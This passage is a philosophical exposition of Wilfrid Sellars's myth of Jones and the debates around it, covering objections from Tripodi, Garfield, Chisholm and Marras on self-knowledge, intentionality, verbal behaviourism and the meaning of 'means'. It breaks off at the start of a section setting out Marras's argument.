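DeVries's account is consistent, but the lover in his example has an ability that Ryleans aren't supposed to have in the story. The lover says that he is ready to run to the woman he loves, and he hasn't learned this by watching his own behaviour. If Ryleans can report their own short-lived dispositions in this way, they have special access to something about themselves before Jones arrives. DeVries also doubts that Triplett's cases concern thought. They rely on pictures and silent words, and he compares equating these with thinking to taking everything yellow and sparkly for gold. Triplett replies that having such pictures and silent words is what most people mean by thinking.

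### Does Dick know his thoughts as we know ours?

Tripodi considers the assumption about training fatal. He argues that Dick never ends up like us, because we can report a thought the first time we have it, while Dick needs separate training for each thought. If Jones has trained him to respond to the thought that the sun is rising by thinking that he is having that thought, he would still need training to do the same with the thought that the carpet is green.

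Tripodi doubts that Sellars has a good answer, but one seems available. The meta-thought "I am thinking that the carpet is green" contains the thought it is about, so Dick may only need to learn to put "I am thinking that" in front of whatever he is thinking. Similarly, a child who can repeat what her mother says, with "Mum says that" in front, doesn't need a separate lesson for each sentence. This goes beyond attaching one response to one stimulus, so it isn't Skinner's kind of learning. But Sellars had already departed from Skinner by letting an unobserved thought be the stimulus, and he told Castañeda that he would speak of an "associative connection" instead of a conditioned response.

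Tripodi also objects that Jones will sometimes applaud at the wrong moment, because behaviour is an imperfect guide to thought. Sellars could reply that no knowledge is infallible, and that behaviour is often a good guide. If a woman says she should go to New York, walks into a travel agency and buys a ticket, we can be fairly sure what she is thinking. Tripodi accepts that self-knowledge is fallible too, but thinks the deeper problem is Dick's justification for his claims. If someone asks what right we have to say that we are thinking about rain, we can answer that we have the thought. Dick's right rests on Jones's theory and on the reliability of his training, and the evidence for both is behaviour. Dick no longer makes an inference, but his claim still depends on one for its justification, so he can report his thoughts only in a thin sense of "report".

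This is the most serious objection to the last part of the story, but it may also rule out knowledge that Tripodi counts as non-inferential, since the woman who sees the apple also relies on knowing that she is good at recognising apples. A doctor may learn to hear a heart murmur by having a teacher check her verdicts against scans. We trust her because of those scans, but they aren't her reason for saying that a new patient has a murmur. Dick's past behaviour could likewise be why we trust his reports of his thoughts without being his reason for making them. The objection still has some force, because Dick seems to need a theory of his own reliability before he knows what he is thinking, and most people have never considered whether they are reliable.

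### Professing a belief

Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, offers a way to ease that demand, at least for beliefs, by distinguishing two uses of "I believe". Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is usually professing a belief about snow, and could have just said "snow is white". She may have to defend the claim that snow is white, but not the claim that she believes it. Someone in therapy may instead conclude that he believes his father wants to kill him, because nothing else explains his own behaviour. He is introspecting, and he needs evidence about himself, much as he would about another person.

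The distinction also explains G. E. Moore's puzzle about why "It's raining and I don't believe it" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. On Garfield's account, it is absurd if the speaker is professing, because she takes back what she has just asserted. The man in therapy, who is introspecting, can say without absurdity that he believes his father wants to kill him and that his father does not. Garfield finds it ironic that people have the least special authority about themselves when they are introspecting, since a therapist may well know better.

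Garfield wanted to defend the story of Jones against philosophers who had drawn a more extreme conclusion from it. Paul Churchland argued in 1979 that the everyday vocabulary of belief gets its meaning from a theory of human behaviour, and that because this theory is false, there are no beliefs. Garfield replies that a word can originate in a theory and later be used independently of it. "Nervous" was once a scientific term, but people now use it without caring what any scientist says about nerves. This shows that the meaning of "belief" need not depend on a theory, but not that beliefs exist, since "witch" was an everyday word too and there are no witches. Garfield's better argument starts from speech. If utterances exist, are about things and help to explain what people do, and if a belief is a kind of assertion that may or may not be spoken, it is hard to see why only the spoken ones should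 be real.

Garfield also accuses Churchland of bringing back John Locke's idea of an inner sense by which the mind observes its own workings. On this view, a person first senses her inner state and then applies a theory to it. But to have something to reason from, she must already be aware of the state as a state of some kind, and this awareness is another form of the Given. The argument works against anyone who holds this two-stage view, but it is less clear that Churchland held it. In the passage Garfield quotes, Churchland describes self-perception as a trained conceptual response to an inner state, which sounds much like what Jones taught Dick.

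Professing explains less of the silent woman's case. If she says "I think it will rain" as she leaves, she is talking about the weather, but she can't answer with a forecast when someone asks her that evening what went through her mind at ten past eight. Garfield holds that when she says something like "I was just thinking that it would rain", she is noting a tendency she had to profess it. That brings him close to treating her thought as a readiness to speak, although he also insists that there are inner episodes that explain what people do.

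## Chisholm's objection: does speech borrow its meaning from thought?

Jones can model thoughts on sentences only because the Ryleans already know what it is for a sentence to mean something. Roderick Chisholm doubted that they could know this without some idea of what speakers think. He and Sellars argued about it in letters in 1956, published in 1958 as "Intentionality and the Mental".

### Looking for what isn't there

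Chisholm's *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952) had already taken up the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Chisholm's examples concern things that may not exist. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are none, but he can't sit in a tub unless there is a tub. A horse can expect oats that never arrive, but it can't eat them.

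Chisholm turned this contrast into a test for sentences. A simple sentence is intentional if it contains a noun phrase without implying either that something fits the phrase or that nothing does. "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" passes, because he could have sought it whether or not it existed. "William James shot a tiger" fails, because there must have been a tiger for him to shoot.

Some sentences pass the test for intentionality although they have nothing to do with minds. "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" passes because there may be no more hurricanes. But we can reword it as "If there were a hurricane, it would damage the roof", which Chisholm counted as non-intentional. ("This lizard is smaller than a dragon" also passes, but he set such comparisons aside.) He read Brentano as claiming that nobody can reword sentences about believing, hoping or looking for something in this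 way. If Brentano's claim is right, Ryle's approach faces a problem, because we can't reword "She thinks that it will rain" as we did the sentence about the roof. Inventing a technical term doesn't help. A psychologist may say that a dog has a "food-expectancy", but she can probably explain the term only by saying that the dog expects food.

Sentences about language pass the test too. Chisholm took "'The Holy Grail' refers to a certain goblet" as shorthand for a claim about people, that English speakers use those words to refer to the goblet. He expected general agreement and gave no argument. Much of his later dispute with Sellars was about whether he was entitled to assume this.

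### The dog and the aunt

If Brentano was wrong about signs, someone should be able to say what makes a noise a sign without mentioning what anyone believes or expects. Chisholm examined two attempts. According to one, a sign is a substitute for the thing it signifies, because it affects the hearer as that thing would. A bell that always rings before meals makes a dog salivate, as food does. But if sharing any effect were enough, all stimuli would be signs of one another, since they all excite some nerves. If the bell and the food had to share every effect, the bell would be a sign of food only if the dog tried to eat it. And if the bell had to have an effect that only food can have, only food could be a sign of food.

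The other attempt, which Chisholm found more promising, treats a sign as preparing the hearer for something. The bell puts the dog into a state in which it will be surprised if food doesn't come, and will have what Bertrand Russell called a "yes-feeling" if it does. Chisholm allowed that physiologists might one day describe this state in bodily terms, in both dogs and infants.

He then considered a man who hears that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. On this theory, the man is now in a state in which he would be surprised if she weren't there. But he won't be surprised if he never goes to the station, or if he goes and doesn't look for her. He may look and take a stranger for his aunt, or go to the bus terminal believing it is the railway station. We can add a condition to exclude each case, but the conditions need words such as "looks for", "takes to be" and "believes", which the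 theory was supposed to do without. Seven years later, Chomsky found much the same difficulty in Skinner's account of belief.

Chisholm concluded only that "the presumption lies with the thesis of Brentano" until someone produced a theory that worked. He didn't claim that the failure of two theories shows that a third must fail, and it doesn't. His examples also have less force against Sellars, because they count against reducing meaning to stimulus and response, which Sellars didn't want to do.

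### Words without thoughts

In the letters Chisholm went further and made a claim about what depends on what. Thoughts, he wrote in a sentence that Rosenthal quotes, "would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", but nothing would be intentional if thoughts weren't. He later called his position the primacy of the intentional and defended it at length. Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, gives the example of the German word "Pferd", which refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

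1. Thoughts are about things, and so are meaningful words.
2. Thoughts would be about things even if there were no words.
3. Words would not be about anything if there were no thoughts.
4. So words are about things only because they express thoughts that are about things.
5. So to explain what a word means, we have to mention the thoughts that people use it to express.

Many philosophers find it natural to think that speech gets its meaning from thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives nearly the same account, on which words have content insofar as speakers use them to convey what is in their minds.

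Step 3 is hard to deny. If the wind scratched "Hund" into the sand of an uninhabited planet, the marks wouldn't mean dog. Step 2 is ambiguous. It may mean only that people can think without saying anything at the time, which the woman with the umbrella illustrates and Sellars accepts. Or it may mean that there could be thoughts in a world where nobody had ever had a language. The best examples for this stronger claim are creatures like the horse waiting for its oats. But Chisholm had conceded that he hadn't ruled out describing simple animal cases without intentional terms. Someone who believes that animals think can still accept the stronger claim, but these examples aren't enough to establish it.

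Sellars mainly disagreed with step 5. He agreed that thoughts cause meaningful speech, but held that speech comes first in the order of knowing. Similarly, a hunter who has never seen a bear can describe the hollows it leaves in the mud, sort them by size and number of toes, and only then wonder what made them.

Chisholm could reply that the hunter is describing hollows, and that to call them footprints is already to say that a foot made them. In his view "means" is like "footprint", because saying that a word means something is partly saying that it expresses a thought. The fact that thoughts cause speech doesn't settle the dispute, since the feet come first whether we call the marks hollows or footprints.

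### Why Chisholm saw a paradox

At first Chisholm took Sellars for a logical behaviourist about meaning. On that reading, "'Hund' means dog" would be shorthand for how Germans use the word and are disposed to use it. Sellars rejected this reading. Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, points out that both men opposed behaviourist reductions but disagreed over whether an analysis of "'p' means p" must refer to thoughts.

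This looked paradoxical to Chisholm. If "'Hund' means dog" isn't about what Germans think, it would seem to be about the noises they make, when they make them and what they do next. These are physical facts, so it should be possible in principle to state them in physical terms. Yet Sellars denied that anyone could translate the statement into such terms. Chisholm's 1952 paper makes the difficulty sharper. He thought that, apart from comparisons, every intentional sentence in ordinary English either describes a psychological attitude or can be put into non-intentional words, though he left open whether this held for some sentences about possibility and about what ought to be. Sellars seemed to be claiming that sentences about meaning do neither.

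Sellars responded by denying that these sentences describe a relation between a word and a thing. In the London lectures, he had held that "'rot' means red" conveys that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English, though he fully worked out this idea only later. On this view, "'Einhorn' means unicorn" in effect compares two words, rather than a word with an animal. That would explain why the sentence can be true although there are no unicorns, and why it passes Chisholm's test without being about anyone's mind.

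It would also explain why physical description isn't enough. To call a piece of wood a bishop is to classify it by the moves that the rules of chess allow it, not to describe its shape, its weight or what the players have in mind. Someone could describe the position of every atom on the board without saying which piece is the bishop.

This seems to remove the apparent contradiction, but it probably wouldn't have persuaded Chisholm. He could reply that there are rules of chess only because people have thoughts about how to play, and that the job of the word "red" is to express thoughts about red things. If so, we can't describe the word's job without mentioning thoughts. Sellars needed to do just that, without reducing the job to a list of noises and movements. In 1956 he had little more than a sketch of how to do so.

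Noras (2004), in *Sellars vs. Chisholm on Thinking, Introspection, and Language*, argues that Chisholm restated his view in the letters more than he argued for it. This seems fair about the move from step 4 to step 5. Chisholm's premises are about what would exist if something else didn't, and he doesn't explain how they support a conclusion about which concept we need in order to understand another. A methodological behaviourist can accept every premise and still introduce the concept of meaning first. Chisholm aimed his most detailed arguments, about the dog and the aunt, at a reduction that Sellars had also given up.

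### Starting from thought

Chisholm partly answers that complaint in a 1984 paper. He proposes choosing between the two orders by seeing which leads to the simpler set of concepts. He then tries to build an account of reference without relying on any undefined notion of meaning, language or representation.

Chisholm begins with three undefined notions: attributing a property to something, considering something as having a property, and endeavouring to bring something about. He holds that all attribution is at bottom attribution to oneself. Suppose that just one person lives across the street from a woman, and she takes herself to live across from just one person, who is married. She thereby believes her neighbour to be married, though she has directly attributed a property only to herself. The proposal explains how a belief can be about another person without any inner sentence in which a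 name stands for that person, though it may seem odd to treat a belief about a neighbour as a belief about oneself.

It also solves a puzzle about self-knowledge that Castañeda had raised. Chisholm imagines several doctors wired to diagnostic instruments, with the results shown on a screen without names. One of them points to a profile and says that this person is ill, without realising that the profile is his own. He believes that a certain person is ill, and he is that person, but he doesn't believe himself to be ill.

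To explain language in terms of belief, Chisholm needs an account of conveying, which takes more than causing a thought in someone. In an example from Kant, a man packs his luggage so that people will think he is leaving on a journey. They draw the conclusion he wants, but he hasn't told them anything. On Chisholm's account, a speaker who conveys something makes an utterance to get his listener to believe that he is thinking of something in a certain way. He does this so that she will think of it that way too, and he believes that, if he succeeds, it will be because she sees that he intended her to.

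On Chisholm's account, a speaker uses a word to designate a particular horse if he is trying to convey something about that horse and the word is the part of his utterance meant to bring the horse to the listener's mind. The definition of sense is similar, except that the expression is meant to bring a property to mind, such as being a horse. Chisholm agreed that there can be a causal explanation of how hearing a name makes someone think of its bearer, but he denied that this explains what it is to think of the bearer. His own account does not explain this either, because he took "considering" as undefined.

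Something has to be undefined, so this isn't an error. But Chisholm takes for granted that thoughts can be about things, so he doesn't explain how a physical creature could have thoughts about horses. His appeal to simplicity doesn't decide the matter against Sellars either. He describes his opponents as holding that words refer to things independently of anyone's thoughts, by a relation that nobody can explain further. But Sellars believed that thoughts cause meaningful utterances, and he tried to explain what we are doing when we say that a word means something. To show that his own scheme was simpler, Chisholm would have had to compare it with that explanation.

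The definitions also don't fit speech that isn't meant for anyone else. They require a listener, or at least someone the speaker hopes to reach. But a woman alone at her window may say "It will rain" with no wish to convey anything, and her words are still about rain. Chisholm could answer that they have this meaning because other people use them, on other occasions, to convey thoughts about rain. That is plausible, but it makes the meaning of her words depend on a practice of communication, and it isn't obvious that thinking aloud is secondary to communication in this way.

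### Two ways to express a thought

Sellars had already treated this difference as important in the last part of "Language as Thought and as Communication", published in 1969. There he looked back at the correspondence and found two faults in his own position. He had failed to separate what a person expresses from what an utterance expresses, and he had lacked a clear account of sentences of the form "E means ...".

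When a woman tells her husband that it will rain, she expresses her thought in the sense that she acts with the purpose of letting him know what she thinks. When she says the same words at the window, the utterance may still express her thought, although she isn't using it to do anything. Step 4 of Chisholm's argument, that words are about things only because they express thoughts, may be persuasive partly because it doesn't distinguish these two senses of "express". If the word always stands for a purposeful act, we can't say what a speaker is expressing without saying what she intends, so an account of meaning has to mention thought from the start. But if an utterance can express a thought by being its natural outcome, it is an open question whether we need to know about the thought to understand the utterance.

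The distinction weakens Chisholm's case without refuting it, since he could insist that an utterance with no thought behind it, purposeful or not, is only noise. Sellars agreed that such an utterance is only noise. By 1958 the two men also agreed that thoughts cause meaningful speech, and that a description of behaviour can't replace talk of meaning. They still disagreed about whether someone could understand the word "means" without having a concept of thought. Chisholm found it evident that nobody could, while Sellars had imagined people who did.

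The other fault was more damaging. A story can show that something is possible only if the story is coherent. This one is coherent only if the Ryleans could understand "means" without the concept of thought, and Chisholm was asking whether they could. Sellars therefore needed to explain what the Ryleans were saying when they said that "rot" means red, and he later admitted that he hadn't had a clear explanation.

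## Verbal behaviourism worked out, 1969 to 1974

By the end of the 1960s, Sellars had the explanation of "means" that was missing from his letters to Chisholm. He developed it in *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969) and *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974). The second paper also contains a behaviourist account of thinking, which he named Verbal Behaviorism and considered inadequate. Sellars took substantial parts of that paper from his replies to critics, including Marras.

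Sellars started from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between three kinds of theory of meaning. The first treats language as the medium in which people think, the second treats it as a means of communication, and the third looks at social acts such as promising. Harman held that each later kind depends on the one before. To make a promise, a speaker must communicate what she is promising, and a theory of how people communicate thoughts needs an account of what thoughts are. Sellars agreed, and offered verbal behaviourism as a theory of the first kind. Chisholm would also have put thought before communication, but the verbal behaviourist holds that this thought is already verbal.

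### Saying it or being about to say it

Two formulas state the position, with "p" standing for any sentence, such as "it will rain":

- To think that p is to say "p" candidly, or to have a short-term proximate propensity to say "p".
- To believe that p is to have a settled disposition to think that p, in the sense just given, whenever the question whether p arises.

The primary case of thinking that p is saying "p". A disposition to say "p" is "proximate" when the speaker is very close to saying it. A historian could say thousands of things about the French Revolution, but at any moment she is about to say very few of them, and only those count as what she is thinking. Jones, the genius in Sellars's story, posited thoughts that resemble speech, whereas the verbal behaviourist holds that when we report what someone is thinking, we are reporting what she said or was about to say.

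A propensity by definition tends to be realised, so something must have stopped the woman with the umbrella from speaking. The verbal behaviourist answers that she was not in a thinking-out-loud frame of mind. Children learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, and Sellars suggests picturing the result as a general on-off switch in the child's wiring. The child says what she thinks when the switch is on, and only gets as far as being about to say it when the switch is off.

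This model doesn't require any movement, as Watson's silent speech does. The switch doesn't select among thoughts, so it can't explain tact. When a host says "How lovely to see you" while thinking that his guest is an hour early, the switch is off, and the greeting is a different kind of speech, which he chose for its effect.

Sellars introduces the switch as something we might suppose if we were theorising. A Rylean can observe that his neighbour has stopped talking and still acts sensibly, but he would be guessing that a switch inside her is the cause. So the model needs a little theory about what is inside people to explain how they think silently.

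The formula for belief avoids Chomsky's objection about Sophocles' lost plays, because a believer need only be ready to say that they are lost when the question arises, whether or not she wants to say it aloud. But the formula may count too much as belief. If we ask a woman whether 3,017 is odd, she is ready to say "yes" almost at once, though it would be strange to claim she has believed it since she learned to count. The verbal behaviourist would have to explain what makes a disposition settled, and it isn't obvious how he could do that without using the notion of belief.

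### Why thinking-out-loud is not an action

Sellars uses "say" in a narrower sense than ordinary English does, and admits that this sense is contrived. It covers only thinking-out-loud, which is spontaneous and not meant to get anything done. It includes what a woman murmurs at her window but not her warning to her husband.

This gives him an account of candour that doesn't require the speaker's words to match a hidden thought. A lie lacks candour because the liar is using it for a purpose. Having a purpose involves thinking, but the verbal behaviourist can treat that thinking as a further propensity, perhaps to say "I'll tell her it's dry outside". He therefore explains lying through candid speech, without needing a prior notion of what the liar really thinks.

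Sellars also denied that thinking-out-loud is an action. He used "action" to mean something a person can do intentionally or decide to do. A man can decide to look in the next room, but he can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Sellars held that drawing an inference and forming a volition aren't actions either. Some mental activities are actions, such as working on a mathematical problem or pondering what to wear, but they consist of shorter thoughts that are not. A man who decides to ponder what to wear may think "That jacket is too warm" without having decided to think it.

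The point may look like a quibble, but Sellars thought that the opposite assumption leads straight to the view he was resisting. Suppose that everything anyone says is an action:

1. Noticing a burglar, drawing a conclusion and forming a volition are not actions.
2. So none of them could consist in saying anything.
3. But they have content, because they are about burglars and jackets.
4. So there must be non-verbal thoughts with content, and these must guide speech, since an action needs some thought behind it.
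5. Language is then an instrument for expressing those thoughts, or for making other people believe that we have them.

Chisholm's 1984 definitions, on which a speaker always intends a listener to recognise what he is trying to do, fit this picture closely. Sellars rejected the initial supposition. If some speech just comes out of people, as laughter does, then noticing a burglar can consist in saying "There's a burglar". Being able to hold such a remark back doesn't show that the speaker decides to make it, since people can also hold back a laugh, and they don't normally decide to laugh. This removes one argument for wordless thoughts behind speech, though there might be other reasons to believe in them.

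### Clocks and children

If speaking a language means following its rules, the verbal behaviourist faces a regress. To follow a rule, rather than just happen to conform to it, a learner has to know what it requires. On the behaviourist's account, she can think about the rule only if she can say what it is. So she would need a language in which to learn her first language, and another in which to learn that one. If she instead grasped the rules without words, she would have the wordless thoughts that the behaviourist is trying to do without.

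Sellars's solution was to distinguish two kinds of rule. "Wind the clock on Sundays" concerns what someone ought to do. "Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour" concerns how things ought to be, and a clock neither understands nor obeys it. As O'Shea explains in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (2018), Sellars called an ought-to-do a rule of action and an ought-to-be a rule of criticism. It makes sense to criticise a clock that strikes at ten past, but not a piece of chalk for the way it falls, because people make and mend clocks to strike on time. The ought-to-be for clocks therefore implies an ought-to-do for clockmakers.

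Rules of criticism also apply to people. Sellars held that we ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved. Nobody can feel sorrow by deciding to, but we may think badly of a man who feels none.

On his view, a small child conforms to rules of this kind when she speaks. Her parents accept that children ought to respond to red things with "red", and conclude that they ought to smile when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's", as Sellars puts it. The child's speech is pattern-governed behaviour. It shows a pattern because her parents reinforced what fitted and discouraged what didn't, and she need not intend the pattern or have any concept of it. Sellars compares this with the dances of bees, whose pattern was produced by natural selection rather than by trainers.

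The mechanism is still Skinner's, except that the trainers now have a standard in mind. The rule therefore helps to explain why the child says "red", even though she has never heard of the rule. This stops the regress for any particular child, because her parents already have a language in which to think about rules, but it does not explain where the first trainers came from. The bees' dances suggest that regular signals could have evolved before anyone could judge them correct or incorrect. But bees do not correct each other's dancing, and some of our ancestors must have begun to correct each other's signals.

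In time the child becomes a trainer herself. She learns to respond to words as she does to tables, and to say that someone has just said "two and two make four". She can then criticise what other people say, and eventually what she says herself. Sellars thought that children grope in all these directions at once, rather than learning first to talk about things and only afterwards to talk about words, as if they were building a layer cake.

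### From the sky to the umbrella

Sellars held that every language needs three types of pattern-governed behaviour. In language entry transitions, a speaker responds with suitable words to what she perceives or to certain of her own states. In intra-linguistic moves, she goes from some words to others, as when she draws a conclusion. In language departure transitions, her words lead to action, as when she says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. A woman thinking out loud goes through all three if she looks up and says "Black clouds", adds "so it will rain", then says "I'll take the umbrella" and takes it.

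This partly answers the question of why a readiness to speak should cause any action other than speech. The silent woman's parents trained her so that saying "I'll take the umbrella" normally leads to her taking it. If being about to say the words has the same connections as saying them, she takes her umbrella for the same reason as a woman who says them aloud. But trainers can only reward or correct what they hear and see. The verbal behaviourist therefore has to rely on a claim about what is inside the child. The claim, which may be true, is that when she learns to keep quiet, the switch blocks her voice and leaves every other connection intact.

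Chomsky's objection about the painting doesn't apply to the three patterns, though they may sound like Skinner's stimuli and responses, because Sellars's account doesn't require a painting to determine what someone says about it. He thought that the most important uniformities in speech are negative, and that the rules therefore work more as constraints than as incentives. For example, a competent speaker tends not to call a red wall green, or to say that it is raining and that it isn't. Such constraints leave her free to make many different remarks about the painting, so they don't explain why she made a particular one.

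Sellars also insisted that an adequate conception of "pattern" must cover what Wittgenstein had called knowing how to go on, which includes producing sentences that nobody has said before. He thought language couldn't work without this ability. But calling it a pattern doesn't explain how a child acquires it from a limited number of smiles and corrections.

### Inferring and exercising a right

Intra-linguistic moves remain pattern-governed when the speaker has grown up and could state the rules. Sellars illustrates this with two men, Jones and Smith (this Jones is not the genius of the earlier story). Jones says:

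"All men are mortal. So, no non-mortals are men."

Smith's version is longer. He reasons that if he is entitled to "All men are mortal", he is also entitled to "No non-mortals are men". He is entitled to the first, so he states it. He then concludes that he is entitled to the second and states it too.

Jones and Smith both say "All men are mortal" and then "No non-mortals are men", but Sellars holds that only Jones infers the second sentence from the first. Jones has learned to go on from one sentence to the other, so the conclusion simply comes to him. Smith's two statements, however, are actions. He has reasoned about what he is allowed to say and then said it, like a chess player who checks the rule book and announces that his bishop may move diagonally.

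If all inferring were like Smith's, nobody could ever reach a conclusion. Smith passes from "if I am entitled to the first, I am entitled to the second" and "I am entitled to the first" to "I am entitled to the second". He consults no rule in doing this. If he had to consult one, he would need a further step to apply it, and so on without end, as in Ryle's regress of planning. So at some point Smith must infer as Jones does, without consulting a rule. This seems right whether or not thinking is verbal, since someone who believes in wordless thoughts must also allow that some of them lead to others without anyone consulting a rule.

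### What "und" does

Sellars could now explain what the Ryleans mean by "means". In a 1969 lecture in *Notre Dame Lectures 1969-1986*, he sketched what he called the relational picture of the world, on which language stands in one relation to meanings, the mind in another to the same meanings, and true propositions in a third to facts. He wanted to keep all the ordinary statements that suggest these relations but deny that they describe relations, and statements about meaning were the crucial case.

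The German word "und" makes a good example because it is hard to think of any object for it to stand for. Sellars begins his analysis of "'und' means and" by arguing that a word in quotation marks can stand for all its instances. "'Yellow' is an adjective" is about the instances of the word "yellow" that people speak and write, just as "the lion is tawny" is about lions. Likewise, "'und' means and" is about German "und"s. "Means" then functions as "are", because we use the sentence to say what kind of thing "und"s are.

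In "'Und' means and", the last word names the kind of word "und" is. The speaker shows her listener a word he already knows how to use and tells him that "und" does the same job. She isn't using "and" to join two things, as she normally would, or merely to refer to an English sound. Sellars invented a notation for this, in which •and•, written between dots, stands for any word in any language that does what "and" does in English. The sentence then becomes "German 'und's are •and•s".

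The job of "and" consists of patterns of the kind that trainers maintain. People who have said "It is cold and wet" are ready to say "It is cold" and "It is wet". People who have said the two separately are ready to join them. They avoid saying "It is cold and wet, but it isn't wet". Germans have the same habits with "und", and correct children who don't. Only the job matters, as with chess pieces. A pawn would still be a pawn in Sellars's imaginary Texas chess, where the players use cars as pieces and counties as squares.

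This account fills the gap in Sellars's reply to Chisholm because it doesn't mention inner thoughts. When the Ryleans say that "rot" means red, they are classifying a German word by its function. Their statement also implies that Germans ought to use the word in a certain way, so it does more than describe noises and movements. Chisholm could still point out that parents who correct a child must have thoughts about how she should speak. The verbal behaviourist agrees, but holds that those thoughts are speech or a readiness to speak.

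Functional classification also repairs the first formula, which works only for English speakers as it stands. A German who is about to say "Es wird regnen" isn't about to say "it will rain", but she counts as thinking that it will rain because her sentence has the same function. Since words in two languages rarely have exactly the same function, the repaired formula makes it a matter of degree whether two people have the same thought. This seems acceptable for "it will rain", and perhaps even an advantage for words such as "honour".

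Matsui (2020), in *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism*, describes an objection that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1973, when he commented on Sellars's paper at a conference. In a thought experiment that became famous, Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there would have said "water" on the same sorts of occasion as we did and drawn the same conclusions. Putnam nevertheless thought that their word referred to a different liquid. If so, two words can apparently be used in the same way and differ in meaning.

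One reply is that "water" has a different job on Twin Earth, because entry transitions begin with things in the world rather than with how they look. English speakers learned to respond to water, and the people of Twin Earth learned to respond to something else. Putnam also pointed out that most people who talk about gold couldn't tell it from a good imitation and rely on experts to do so. Functional classification can accommodate this too if the job of "gold" belongs to the whole community. But then what a speaker is thinking when she is ready to say "that's gold" depends partly on experts she has never met.

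### The parrot

A parrot can say "It's raining", but few people suppose that it is therefore thinking about rain. This is awkward for anyone who identifies thinking with saying. The obvious explanation is that thoughts accompany our words but not the parrot's, but this would bring back the hidden thoughts that the verbal behaviourist wanted to remove. Sellars models thoughts on speech that Marras, in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, describes as intelligent, or "nonparroting". Sellars therefore has to explain what makes this speech intelligent without appealing to thoughts behind it.

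Brandt's *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking* presents Wittgenstein's argument that no accompaniment could make the difference. Suppose mental images of colours give our colour words their meaning. We can imagine replacing the images with a chart of samples and names that a speaker consults whenever she mentions a colour. The chart doesn't settle what her words mean, because people can use a chart in various ways. Adding inner words to interpret the chart raises the same question, since people can also recite words in their heads without thinking. The argument seems to work against any accompaniment that itself needs interpreting. Chisholm would say that thoughts don't need interpreting, and Wittgenstein himself called a thought the last interpretation.

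Sellars found the difference in coherence, meaning how utterances fit with one another and with what the speaker perceives and does. He applied the same test to children. A child begins by making noises that only sound like sentences, and adults say that she "said" something by courtesy and in anticipation. She really says it once she has learned how the words work. Nor could we credit a man with saying "It is not raining" if he might just as easily utter "It is raining and it is not raining" when he was serious and the weather mattered. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom O'Shea quotes, later made the same point about parrots. A parrot that squawks "That's red" doesn't treat this as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet".

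This answer works well for parrots, but competent adults can parrot too. A woman may recite a line of verse about rain while she thinks about supper. She knows how to use every word in it, so a lack of coherence in her speech as a whole can't explain why she isn't thinking about rain. The verbal behaviourist can say that this utterance is unconnected with the rest, because she isn't ready to add "so we'll need the umbrella" or to reach for it.

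An actor is a harder case, because he says "It will rain", does reach for an umbrella, and keeps up a coherent performance for two hours. To exclude him, the verbal behaviourist has to consider a still wider pattern of behaviour, which includes his leaving the theatre without a coat. So whether someone's words are a thought can depend on what he would do hours later, and there need be no difference in him at the time between thinking and reciting. Wittgenstein accepted this, because he held that the manner and circumstances in which words occur are what matter. Others will take it as a reason to believe that something was going on inside the woman but not inside the actor.

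### Coarse and fine explanations

Sellars believed in inner episodes. He introduced verbal behaviourism with the warning that it is "radically oversimplified", and that detailed psychological explanations need "inner conceptual episodes", which are verbal only by analogy. In the Notre Dame lecture, he explains why a philosopher would build a theory he doesn't accept. The way we actually talk about minds is too complicated to take in all at once, so he recommends starting with small models, which we understand because we made them, even though they are bound to be largely false. The danger is that we might be satisfied with one and never compare it with the parts of experience it leaves out.

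He called verbal behaviourism a coarse-grained framework and the theory of inner episodes a fine-grained one. They are related much as the gas laws are to the theory of molecules. In the coarse-grained framework, we explain what people do by what they say and are ready to say. The fine-grained theory explains why they say these things and why they become ready to say them.

Suppose we ask a man to multiply seventeen by six in his head, and after three seconds he says "a hundred and two". In coarse-grained terms, he heard the question and became ready to give the answer. The verbal behaviourist can describe what happened in between if the man was briefly on the point of saying "sixty" and then "forty-two". But if he was never about to say any such steps, the coarse-grained framework contains nothing else to explain how he reached the answer. Someone who posits inner episodes can suppose that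 he went through those steps anyway, and can look for evidence of them in how long he takes or what mistakes he makes.

Functional classification also applies to inner episodes. To call an episode the thought that it will rain is to say that it has the same role among a person's other thoughts as "it will rain" has in speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sellars with the first explicit functionalist account of states that are about something. According to Brandt, we can describe the German word "und" by its sound as well as its role, but we describe thoughts only by their role. He concludes that Sellars isn't committed to a language of inner signs.

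Sellars himself was a little less definite. He remarked that if thinking is much like speech, we could reasonably expect inner words to be made of something, as spoken words are made of sound. He doubted that mental images could play this role. Jones's theory is compatible with either view.

A coarse-grained framework can serve as the model for a better account of thinking even if it isn't a true account itself. But people must be able to understand the model before they build on it, as physicists understood moving balls before they posited molecules. Sellars therefore required his framework to be "methodologically autonomous", which meant that its notions of meaning, reference and truth had to make sense without mentioning inner episodes. Functional classification was supposed to secure this, but Marras doubted that it could.

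## Are semantic categories observable? The first objection, 1973 to 1983

Ausonio Marras knew the dispute between Sellars and Chisholm well. In 1972 he edited *Intentionality, Mind and Language*, an anthology that reprinted their letters, and in 1973 he published two papers on Sellars's account of thought and speech. He and Sellars also wrote to each other between 1972 and 1976. *Abbreviations*, a bibliography of Sellars's writings, lists these letters as unpublished.

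One of Marras's objections is that the semantic categories the Ryleans had before Jones extended them to thoughts are themselves theoretical. If so, someone had to theorise about speech before Jones could theorise about thoughts.

Marras begins one of the 1973 papers by explaining that Sellars's claim belongs to "the order of conceiving", his phrase for the order of knowing. Marras objects that semantic concepts can't have the place Sellars gave them in that order.

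### The argument in steps
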